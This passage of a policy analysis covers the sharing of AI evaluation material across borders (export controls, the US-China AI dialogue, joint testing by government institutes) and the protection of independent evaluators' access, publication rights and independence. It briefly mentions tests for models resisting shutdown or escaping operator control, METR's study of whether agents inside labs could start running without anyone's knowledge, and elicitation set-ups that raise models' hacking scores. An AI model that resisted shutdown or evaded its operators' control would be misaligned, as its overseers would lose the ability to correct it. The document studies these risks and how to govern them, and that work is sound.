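The team can discuss its published benchmark with anyone at the Beijing workshop, including staff of the Beijing Academy, but it should make sure that the benchmark counts as published. Some evaluators put sensitive tasks online behind a form, approve only some applicants and make them promise not to pass the tasks on. That is sensible, but tasks shared this way probably do not count as published.

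The hidden tasks fit neither exclusion because the team has decided not to publish them. Secrecy keeps them out of models' training data but also brings them under the regulations. Short programs with planted flaws are probably EAR99, in which case the team could give them to UK AISI or to its own student without a licence, but not to the Beijing Academy. If the biology tasks include unpublished steps for producing a pathogen on the department's list, the student might need a licence to see them even though the British tester would not.

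Whether the exclusion covers the set-up depends on whether the team plans to publish it. If the team is going to publish it in April, the set-up arises from fundamental research, and the team can talk about it in January. If the technique proves new and powerful, and the team responsibly shares the details only with vetted evaluators, the team gives up the exclusion. The department's list also covers technology for developing intrusion software (software built to get past a computer's defences), so an unpublished technique that makes a model write such software could need a licence. The regulations make an exception for disclosing a security flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, but nobody is responsible for fixing a set-up that simply makes models better at hacking.

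Scores rarely count as technology in the legal sense, because nobody can build a model from knowing that it found 82 of 200 security holes. The contract under which the developer lent the model is a more likely obstacle to sharing them. Transcripts may count as technology, because they can contain working attack code.

Access to the model is a separate problem. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), a Brookings Institution paper by MacCarthy and Schonander, recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic then withdrew Fable from public use. By mid-July the government had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. UK AISI was running Mythos 5 later that month, so at least one foreign government had presumably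 obtained permission. Under an order like this, the Chinese student could not run the tests herself, although she might be free to see the scores.

### The Liccardo–Kiley bill

Two members of Congress from California, Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley, proposed a bill in September 2026 that, according to the Indian news agency IANS, would remove legal barriers that stop American AI safety experts from holding "narrowly defined discussions" with Chinese counterparts. IANS does not name the barriers. They probably include export controls on unpublished technology, and could include antitrust law if rival developers took part.

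The subjects would be loss of human control over AI, failures to keep systems to their intended purposes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and major dangers to cybersecurity, none of which the loan study addresses.

Participants could not share:

- proprietary intellectual property;
- information that could support distillation;
- sensitive cybersecurity or national security information.

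These limits would exclude much of what an evaluator could share. The team's 400 transcripts are outputs of a commercial model, so a cautious lawyer would withhold them even if they contained nothing dangerous. The hacking tasks might count as sensitive cybersecurity information. The team could still discuss its published benchmark, but it needs no new law to do that. The bill would help most with material that is neither restricted nor already public, such as an unpublished scoring method or a half-finished protocol for testing whether a model resists being shut down.

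CAISI would bring together experts from industry, universities and civil society to develop common standards for testing, evaluation and verification. The bill authorises $100 million for it, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

The bill would also direct the State Department and other agencies to negotiate safeguards with China on model testing, independent audits, incident reporting and ways to verify compliance, with monthly updates to Congress. Liccardo argues that the technical work has to start before political leaders can usefully negotiate. That is a good reason to let experts talk early, but if they know their conversations will be used in a negotiation, each side has a reason to hold back a good method until it can get something in return.

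Like Latta's bill, the proposal will lapse at the end of the present Congress unless both chambers pass it first. Some lawmakers want to restrict cooperation instead. MeriTalk describes a bill that would bar organisations controlled by foreign adversaries from using NIST's resources and keep China out of AI standards coalitions unless it met certain trade conditions.

### The network of government institutes

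Allied governments exchange evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose guidance Singapore posted in July. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members renamed it in December 2025. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, which MacCarthy and Schonander regret.

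The members learn about one another's methods by running tests together. In the first exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on answering from a given text without making things up, and on several languages. They found that small differences in how they ran the tests could change the results. Without the joint exercise, a minister comparing two countries' scores might have wrongly attributed a difference between them to the model.

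In 2025 the members tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including French and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. How well the safeguards worked depended on the language and the type of harm. People and a second model both graded the answers, but the model's grading was not equally reliable in all cases. An institute that borrowed the prompts without the grading instructions and human checks could have reached the wrong conclusion about the safeguards in its own language.

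A third exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The members used tasks from public benchmarks and focused on problems of method, because agent testing was too new for them to put much weight on the scores.

These exercises revealed little secret information, because anyone can download Llama and the agent tasks were already public. The exercises are good evidence that joint testing improves methods, but they provide little evidence that governments will share hidden tasks or unreleased models with one another.

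### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on another dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first round in September, during trade talks in New York. 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, quotes the commerce ministry as saying the AI dialogue is part of the framework for those talks. The presidents met in Washington later that month. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they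 agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold the next exchange by November. They do not seem to have defined an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end of the channel.

Bessent brought evaluation methods into the plan on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiators. Its post, reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggests that the round should cover how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve more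 countries. The post does not list testing as a separate subject, but officials could hardly agree on what counts as a serious loss of control without discussing how a tester would detect one.

The same post quotes Jerry McNerney, the Californian state senator behind SB 813, as saying that California could try out cooperation while the federal government moved slowly. A state could easily host a workshop on published methods, but it could not waive federal export controls for attendees.

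Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement after the meeting that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination to address AI's safety risks. Neither account mentions an exchange of testing methods.

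The two governments set their AI dialogue, which was separate from the presidents' meeting, for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on the Chinese news site Caixin (财新网), that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That discussion would lead directly to the subject of testing.

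Running the dialogue alongside trade talks makes it harder to keep the two separate. MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the dialogue because they think each side should adopt safety practices for its own reasons, not in return for chips. But He and Bessent also negotiate on trade, and on 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent remotely. Beijing objected, and its negotiator may now find it hard to treat a testing protocol as a purely technical matter.

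### Whether a test helps a rival

Many people who study the United States and China think the two countries should share tests for dangerous AI capabilities. Sheehan (2026) makes this case in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He calls his approach "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks because it believes this serves its own security, whatever the other does. He thinks one of the most valuable things they could exchange is how to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or escape its operator's control. An accident in either country could harm the other, so each benefits if the other tests well.

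MacCarthy and Schonander propose that specialists meet regularly to exchange testing protocols and ways of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. They point out that people can support both these exchanges and tighter export controls. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants to keep China as far behind as possible, accepts that the United States and China could cooperate on AI safety.

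The main argument against sharing is that a good test of a capability is also a tool for building it. Sheehan himself acknowledges a "fine line" between the two. With the hidden hacking tasks, for example, a developer can let its model attempt each task, use the scorer to mark the results and train the model to succeed more often. Two hundred tasks would be too few to improve a model much, but engineers could use them as a pattern for writing thousands more. The better set-up would help a rival even sooner, because it requires no model training.

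Sheehan suggests comparing a technique's gains in safety and capability. If it made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he would want even an adversary to adopt it. This comparison is useful for safeguards but harder to apply to evaluation methods, because the balance depends on who receives them. The team's set-up raised a model's score by 29 points. A government that had underestimated the model could use the set-up to correct its estimate, but somebody who wants to break into computers could use it to make the model better at helping them.

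Whether a test is safe to share also depends on the danger it measures. Neither government wants a model to escape its operators' control, so a test for that helps both and gives a hostile user little. But each government wants to be able to break into the other's networks, so a very good test of hacking skill could help a rival's intelligence service choose and improve its tools, even if the rival's safety institute had asked for the test in good faith.

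Supporters sometimes reply that Chinese researchers would soon discover the same methods anyway. They may well be right, since Sheehan describes those researchers as extremely inventive. But this makes the decision less important without showing whether to share, because handing over a method the other side already has does little harm and little good.

A rival who sees an institute's full set of biological tasks also learns which risks its officials worry about and which they have missed. Sheehan sees some of this exposure as the purpose of talking, because without information, leaders in each country will assume that the other is neglecting safety to win. He does not expect them to take each other's word, but thinks a serious discussion often shows whether the other side has thought hard about a risk.

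If technical exchange seems too risky, he suggests discussing broader approaches to testing instead. This reveals less, but it also provides less of the reassurance he wants, because any delegation can say that it tests for biological risks. A delegation's explanation of why its early tests failed would be better evidence that it has run some.

### How much the two countries' tests have in common

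An exchange is easier if both sides mean the same thing by a test. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground by comparing documents that American and Chinese organisations had written for domestic audiences. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that accompany new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line in the original and labelled 430 relevant passages by the risk or form of governance each dealt with. They then graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak. Two of them graded each subject separately and settled any disagreement by discussion.

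The paper found that documents from the two countries overlapped strongly on the reliability of AI systems and on telling users how a system works, but only moderately on evaluation and on adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Both countries' documents called for tests before and after release and for standard ways of running them, but they differed on what to test.

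Officials who exchanged only evaluation scores would misunderstand each other if their tests measured different things. Chemical tests are the clearest example. Under American policy, the question was whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon than it would be with the internet alone. The nearest Chinese equivalent, a benchmark from a state-linked think tank, treated hazardous chemicals as a kind of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refuses 98 of 100 questions about chemicals does well on a test of forbidden content, but it fails the American test if its other two answers solve a problem that had defeated a would-be attacker.

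The researchers did not calculate how consistently different people applied the study's labels, so readers have to trust their judgement. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. The documents are also more than two years old, and Siddiqui and colleagues already saw the content of the tests converging in 2024. The study is better evidence of where misunderstandings are likely than of what Chinese laboratories currently test for.

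The two sides could start by comparing definitions and scoring rules, which neither could use to train a model and which are often public already.

### A rule for sorting what to share

Both sides of the dispute accept that some material is harmless and that some could help a rival build a dangerous system. An evaluator can sort her own material by asking these questions in order:

1. Can anyone already get it, without restrictions on passing it on? If so, she can share it.
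2. Could the recipient use it directly to make a model better at something dangerous, or to train a model to pass the test? If so, she should take that part out. If she cannot, she should share it only with a government body that has agreed to limits on its use and that the law allows her to deal with.
3. Would it reveal something about a particular model, or about a government's concerns, that the owner of the information has not agreed to reveal? If so, she needs the owner's consent.

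The second question calls for judgement, and the answer should depend partly on the danger. An evaluator can share more about a test for resistance to shutdown than about a test for hacking. Evaluators who follow the rule still need to check the law, because sharing something harmless can require a licence.

| Item | American export rules | UK AISI | A Chinese institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark | Outside the rules | Share | Share |
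| Hidden hacking tasks | Covered; a licence is needed for the Entity List | Lend, with a ban on passing them on | Describe the types of task and publish a few new samples |
| Elicitation set-up | Outside the rules if the team intends to publish it | Share in confidence | Share once published; hold back the details if it is new and powerful |
| Scores of an unreleased model | Usually not technology, but transcripts may be | Share if the developer agrees | Wait for release, unless the developer and government agree to a warning |

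Publishing the new sample tasks takes them outside the regulations, and because they are not the real tasks, nobody can use them to train a model to pass the hidden test. The team can then discuss the samples freely in Beijing and use them to show what the test measures more clearly than a general description could.

Holding back the set-up is harder to justify if a Chinese institute goes on underestimating its own country's models as a result. Without sharing the set-up, the team could still warn the institute that a single plain prompt may understate a model's skill by a factor of three or more. The institute would then know to look for a better set-up.

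The two governments could go further without breaking the rule. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open, so testers in both countries can download the same one. The two institutes could each run the same published tasks on it, using their own set-ups and machines, and then compare scores. Any large gap would come mainly from their methods, so they could compare time limits, numbers of attempts and scoring rules to find the cause. Neither side would have to share hidden tasks or unreleased models, and the Americans would not have to rent chips to anyone.

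## Protecting researchers' reputations, access and independence

The university team in the worked case could obey every law, keep every promise and still lose access because of its finding. The institute might never lend it programs again, and the developer can leave it out when inviting outsiders to test the next model. Neither step requires legal action, so a legal safe harbour would not prevent it.

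### Harms that need no lawsuit

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who may test their models and in what form. They can also stop inviting someone without giving a reason. The best-known loss of access in AI involved a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In November 2024, they let the public use it through a web page to protest against what they called unpaid testing and publicity work. OpenAI suspended early access for every tester within hours. The artists had broken the programme's terms, so the case is weak evidence of what happens after an unwelcome result. There is no well-documented case of an AI company dropping an evaluator because of an unwelcome result, though a researcher who is never invited back can rarely prove why.

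The evidence of favouritism is also thin. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes. Applicants without such connections sometimes received no reply, though Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that companies may have had too few staff to read the applications.

A contract excerpt in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) requires testers to get the company's written approval before they publish anything. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR and others, but the excerpt does not limit the company's grounds for refusing. No outside evaluator has publicly documented a refusal. The best-known dispute of this kind involved an employee, Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics.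 In 2020 Google told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She objected and lost her job, although Google maintained that she had resigned.

OpenAI's contracts also treat their own terms and the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. One excerpt lets testers disclose what a law or court order requires, but this exception doesn't cover a result that a tester merely thinks CAISI ought to know about. The duty of secrecy in the same excerpt ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but most AI models are obsolete by then.

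Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press reported it.

Amazon's response to a 2019 study is the clearest case of a public attack on evaluators' competence. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had found that Amazon's facial analysis software misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women 31 per cent of the time but made no such mistakes with lighter-skinned men. Amazon executives called the conclusions misleading. Dozens of AI researchers then signed a letter defending the work.

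Motives can also come under attack. During its litigation with Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, asking about their funding and any ties to Musk. These groups were campaigners rather than evaluators. Immunity from lawsuits would not have helped them, because OpenAI was not suing them.

No AI evaluator has publicly shown that it lost a grant because of a result. The nearest case comes from research on social media. Joan Donovan, who studied disinformation at Harvard, alleged in 2023 that the university had closed her project to please Meta after the charity of Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, pledged Harvard $500 million. The university denied this.

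There is also no documented case of an AI evaluator coming under suspicion for sharing test methods with foreign colleagues, but scientists in other fields have come under suspicion over foreign ties. In January 2021, federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on charges of hiding ties to China from a funding agency. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later. The university had paid for his defence, but a doctoral student could not count on the same support.

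### What evaluators said about their dependence in 2026

NPR interviewed evaluators in September 2026 about their relations with the companies whose systems they test. Kokotajlo, who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

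SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological skills, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI had agreed to five, and SecureBio had already narrowed its plans to fit. SecureBio disclosed this because it follows AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions that asks evaluators to report how they worked. AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

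The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, produced the standard. People from METR, SecureBio and the RAND Corporation spoke at its launch, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. AEF-1 also covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and the protection of dangerous details. Adoption is voluntary and the standard binds the evaluator, so it could not make OpenAI grant the other 16 days, but it does let readers see that a clean result came from a four-day test.

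In early 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank in acknowledging that the need for good relations with the companies affected how METR designed the project and which redactions it resisted. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Many careful editors would do the same, but METR says its relationship with the companies was one of the influences.

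Evaluators can have personal as well as financial ties to the companies they assess. METR disclosed in one report that it shared a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people on the project had close relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that evaluators with enough expertise will probably have met the people they assess. For example, since working on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on California's AI law, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the state office that receives incident reports under that law.

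Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. In a field with a few dozen organisations, a long cooling-off period would exclude many of the best-qualified people. A shorter ban on assessing one's former employer, with public disclosure of other ties, would exclude fewer of them.

### Publication rights fixed before testing

A researcher has the most bargaining power before she starts. Once she finishes, the company knows the result, and she has spent months on work she cannot use without its consent.

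METR's project shows that an evaluator can secure in advance the right to publish without company approval. Earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. This time, the companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft one week before publication. METR made minor edits in response, to correct errors or add information.

The companies could also redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. They could leave the project without any announcement at any time before they approved the use of their information.

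An industry can look safer than it is when companies leave an evaluation project without public notice. Suppose 20 companies join and six have serious problems. If three of those six leave quietly, the public report covers 17 companies, three of which have serious problems. Readers see a rate of 18 per cent instead of 30. The evaluator could prevent this by naming every participant at the start and recording who left.

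*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes firmer terms for evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The company and the evaluator would agree on the terms beforehand. The company could remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control, so that nobody could delete a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The report would state whether any redaction mattered to its conclusions.

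The paper also recommends sending serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, and to the government if those bodies fail to act. An evaluator could insist on that route in her contract. It would give her a lawful way to warn officials about a danger she is not free to publish.

A right of reply lets the company respond to the findings without giving it control over publication. The company receives the draft, has a fixed number of days to answer, and can have its answer printed beside the findings. If it misses the deadline, publication goes ahead, so it cannot block publication by delaying its answer.

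### Access from a neutral body and money from elsewhere

Publication rights do little for researchers who cannot get access. A neutral body could choose among applicants using published criteria and give reasons for refusals. To avoid favouring famous institutions, it could fill some places by lottery among all applicants who meet the security requirements, so that newcomers would not need connections to be chosen.

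New laws only partly protect evaluators' independence. Illinois has had a law since July that will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, although NPR reported in September that no law required third-party evaluations. Under the Illinois law, the developer hires the auditor. The proposed FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license the organisations that assess developers every six months. Licensing lets a government exclude bad evaluators, but if developers can choose among the licensed ones, they can still pick the most lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this.

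Money raises the same problem. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and promises that payment never depends on the result. That rules out the most direct kind of pressure, but it does not reassure an evaluator who fears losing the next contract over an unwelcome report.

METR turns down fees from AI companies, which an organisation without donors could not do. This removes only part of its dependence on them, because they still supply access to their models. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens (the units in which companies charge for use of their models).

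A government can pay instead. SecureBio belongs to a group of organisations that won a European Commission contract to monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. Over three years it will supply the Commission with tests and check their quality. Companies whose models do badly on those tests cannot cut its pay. But public money can also create a conflict of interest when the finding concerns a government's own test. If the university team depended on grants from the institute, it would have the same reason to soften its report as a company's contractor.

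In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue for separating who pays for evaluations from who carries them out. One way is a common fund. Developers would pay in according to their size, and a body they did not control would choose the evaluators and set the fees. Developers could still lobby to shrink the fund, so a law should fix the contributions for several years at a time. Kalkar and colleagues come from organisations that evaluate AI and would benefit from more money for the work. Their argument still deserves attention, because independent evaluation now depends largely on the goodwill of a few companies.

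### Anonymous reports and credit

Removing names from reports protects the identity of AI evaluators less well than that of pilots who file safety reports, because so few groups run each AI test. A coordinator can make it harder to guess who wrote a report by combining findings from several teams, or by waiting to share them until more people have tested the model.

A researcher who reports anonymously also loses credit for her work, which a doctoral student may need more than anyone. She can stay anonymous now and still be able to claim credit later by using a hash, the short code described earlier for proving that a file has not changed. She puts her name, the report and a long random number into one file and publishes only the file's hash. If she later decides it is safe, she releases the file, and anyone can confirm that she had written the report by the date the hash was published. Without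 the random number, somebody who had the report could try each likely author's name until the hash matched.

### Whom whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws mostly forbid an employer to punish its own workers for reporting wrongdoing. The typical AI evaluator works for somebody else.

| Law | Employees | Contractors | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | No | No |
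| US law on federal contracts and grants | Staff of organisations that hold them | Subcontractors' staff and some individuals | University staff on a federal grant, against their own university |
| British employment law | Yes | Some, depending on how they work | No, except against their own employer |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes | Yes, including the self-employed and suppliers' staff | Probably not, unless they have a working relationship with the company |

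SB 53 lets covered employees report a serious danger to California's Attorney General or to federal authorities, and bars contracts that would prevent them from doing so. It doesn't protect engineers in other parts of the company or contracted testers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also cover independent contractors, but not outsiders who test a model through their own accounts.

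The European directive comes closest to covering evaluators. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work and could suffer for reporting it, which clearly covers contracted evaluators. An academic who depends on a company for access might argue that it covers her too. But according to the directive's preamble, the protection exists because people depend on someone for work, and few courts have considered a case like hers.

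These laws also generally cover only reports of a breach of the law, a danger to the public or something similarly grave. The university team found that a government test used too weak a prompt, which is probably just a mistake. A researcher with such a finding has to rely on a contract for protection, even if she belongs to a group that whistleblower law covers.

### When the researcher is wrong

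Companies and agencies have good reason to fear mistakes by evaluators, who can be wrong even when they act in good faith. A false report that a model helps people make weapons could delay a product and frighten its customers. A false report that a government's test is too weak could lead ministers to restrict a harmless model.

In 2019, Amazon complained that the researchers had tested its software for classifying faces, not its software for matching them to identities, and said police should use a stricter confidence setting for matching. Neither point disproved the error rates, but readers concerned about wrongful arrests needed to know which product the researchers had tested. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's AI Safety Institute, advises evaluators to state why they developed a test and the contexts to which its results apply.

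OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists similar details that an assessment should disclose, including the system tested, its tools, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. Some of this may be dangerous to publish. The Canadian institute therefore combines openness with what UK AISI, in its summary, calls "selective disclosure", withholding hacking datasets, for example. A company can see the withheld details in confidence during the review.

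Evaluators should also report how many checks they ran. If a team runs 20 independent checks on a sound model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Publishing only the one alarming result would mislead readers, even with a correctly calculated interval around it. The team should list all 20 checks and repeat the alarming one on new tasks before anyone acts on the result.

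Review before publication catches other errors. The company may know that the team used an outdated version of the model or misread a log, and Brundage and colleagues propose giving it a structured chance to correct such errors without undue influence on the conclusions. To keep the review fair, the team can ask for objections in writing, with evidence, and answer each one. An independent reviewer could settle disputes over secrets within a week or so, while the team publishes everything not in dispute.

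Reviewers will miss some errors. SecureBio publishes a list of corrections when it finds a mistake or changes its mind, and it does not let developers redact unfavourable results. A correction should reach everyone who received the original, including officials who saw it in confidence, because they may have acted on it. Companies and agencies should have the same duty. If Amazon had accused the researchers of an error they had not made, it would have owed them a correction as prominent as the accusation.

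### A short agreement between a university team and a government institute

The points below suit the worked case, in which an institute lends a university team its hidden programs. The time limits are suggestions. Lawyers would need to adapt the wording to the country's public-records and secrecy laws.

| Point | Main terms | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Access | The institute lends the test for 12 months. It may end or refuse a loan only for listed reasons, given in writing. An outside panel hears appeals within 10 working days. | Exclusion and favouritism |
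| 2. Publication | The team may publish its scores, methods and prompts 90 days after reporting them. The tasks stay secret until the institute retires them. | Veto on publication |
| 3. Review and reply | The institute has 15 working days to identify factual errors and secret material. The team decides the wording and prints a reply of up to 500 words. | Veto on publication; misleading results |
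| 4. Confidentiality | Only listed items are secret. Team members may always speak to regulators, legislators, courts and their own lawyers. The agreement itself is public. | Gagging |
| 5. Accuracy | The team states its settings, its uncertainty and the number of checks it ran. Either side corrects an error within five working days and tells every recipient. | Misleading results |
| 6. Public criticism | Both sides may criticise each other's work if they give evidence. The institute takes any allegation of misconduct to the university before it speaks to the press. | Attacks on competence or motive |
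| 7. Money | The institute pays agreed costs in advance, whatever the result, and has no say over the team's other grants. | Lost funding |
| 8. Foreign contacts | The team lists its foreign members, partners and funders. The institute raises any objection within 10 working days, and both sides keep a signed record. | Suspicion over foreign contacts |
| 9. Credit | The institute names the team when it corrects the test. Any member may ask to stay anonymous. | Lost credit; pressure on individuals |
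| 10. Retaliation | Neither the institute nor the university may penalise a student, employee or contractor for an honest report. | Gaps in whistleblower law |

Because of point 10, the university has to sign as well as the team's leader. It employs the researchers and could give in to pressure from a donor or a ministry.

The team would find it hard to prove that the institute had refused a loan out of resentment. For a year after an unfavourable report, the agreement could therefore require the institute to show the panel a reason for refusal unconnected with the report. If the institute failed, the loan of test data would continue, which would be more useful to the team than damages two years later.

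Under point 7, the team still takes money from the body whose test it assesses. If the team can pay its own costs, it should remove the payment and keep the rest.

Point 8 binds only the institute, so prosecutors and immigration officials can still act, and the team still has to follow export rules. But the record would show that the team had hidden nothing from the institute. That would help a researcher in Chen's position, because prosecutors accused Chen of concealment.

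The developer has not signed either, and its terms of service could forbid the team to publish or to show the transcripts to the institute. Before the first run, the team should ask the developer for a short letter accepting points 2 to 4 for this study. If the developer refuses, the team can run the institute's programs on a downloadable model to find out whether the weak prompt understates that model too.
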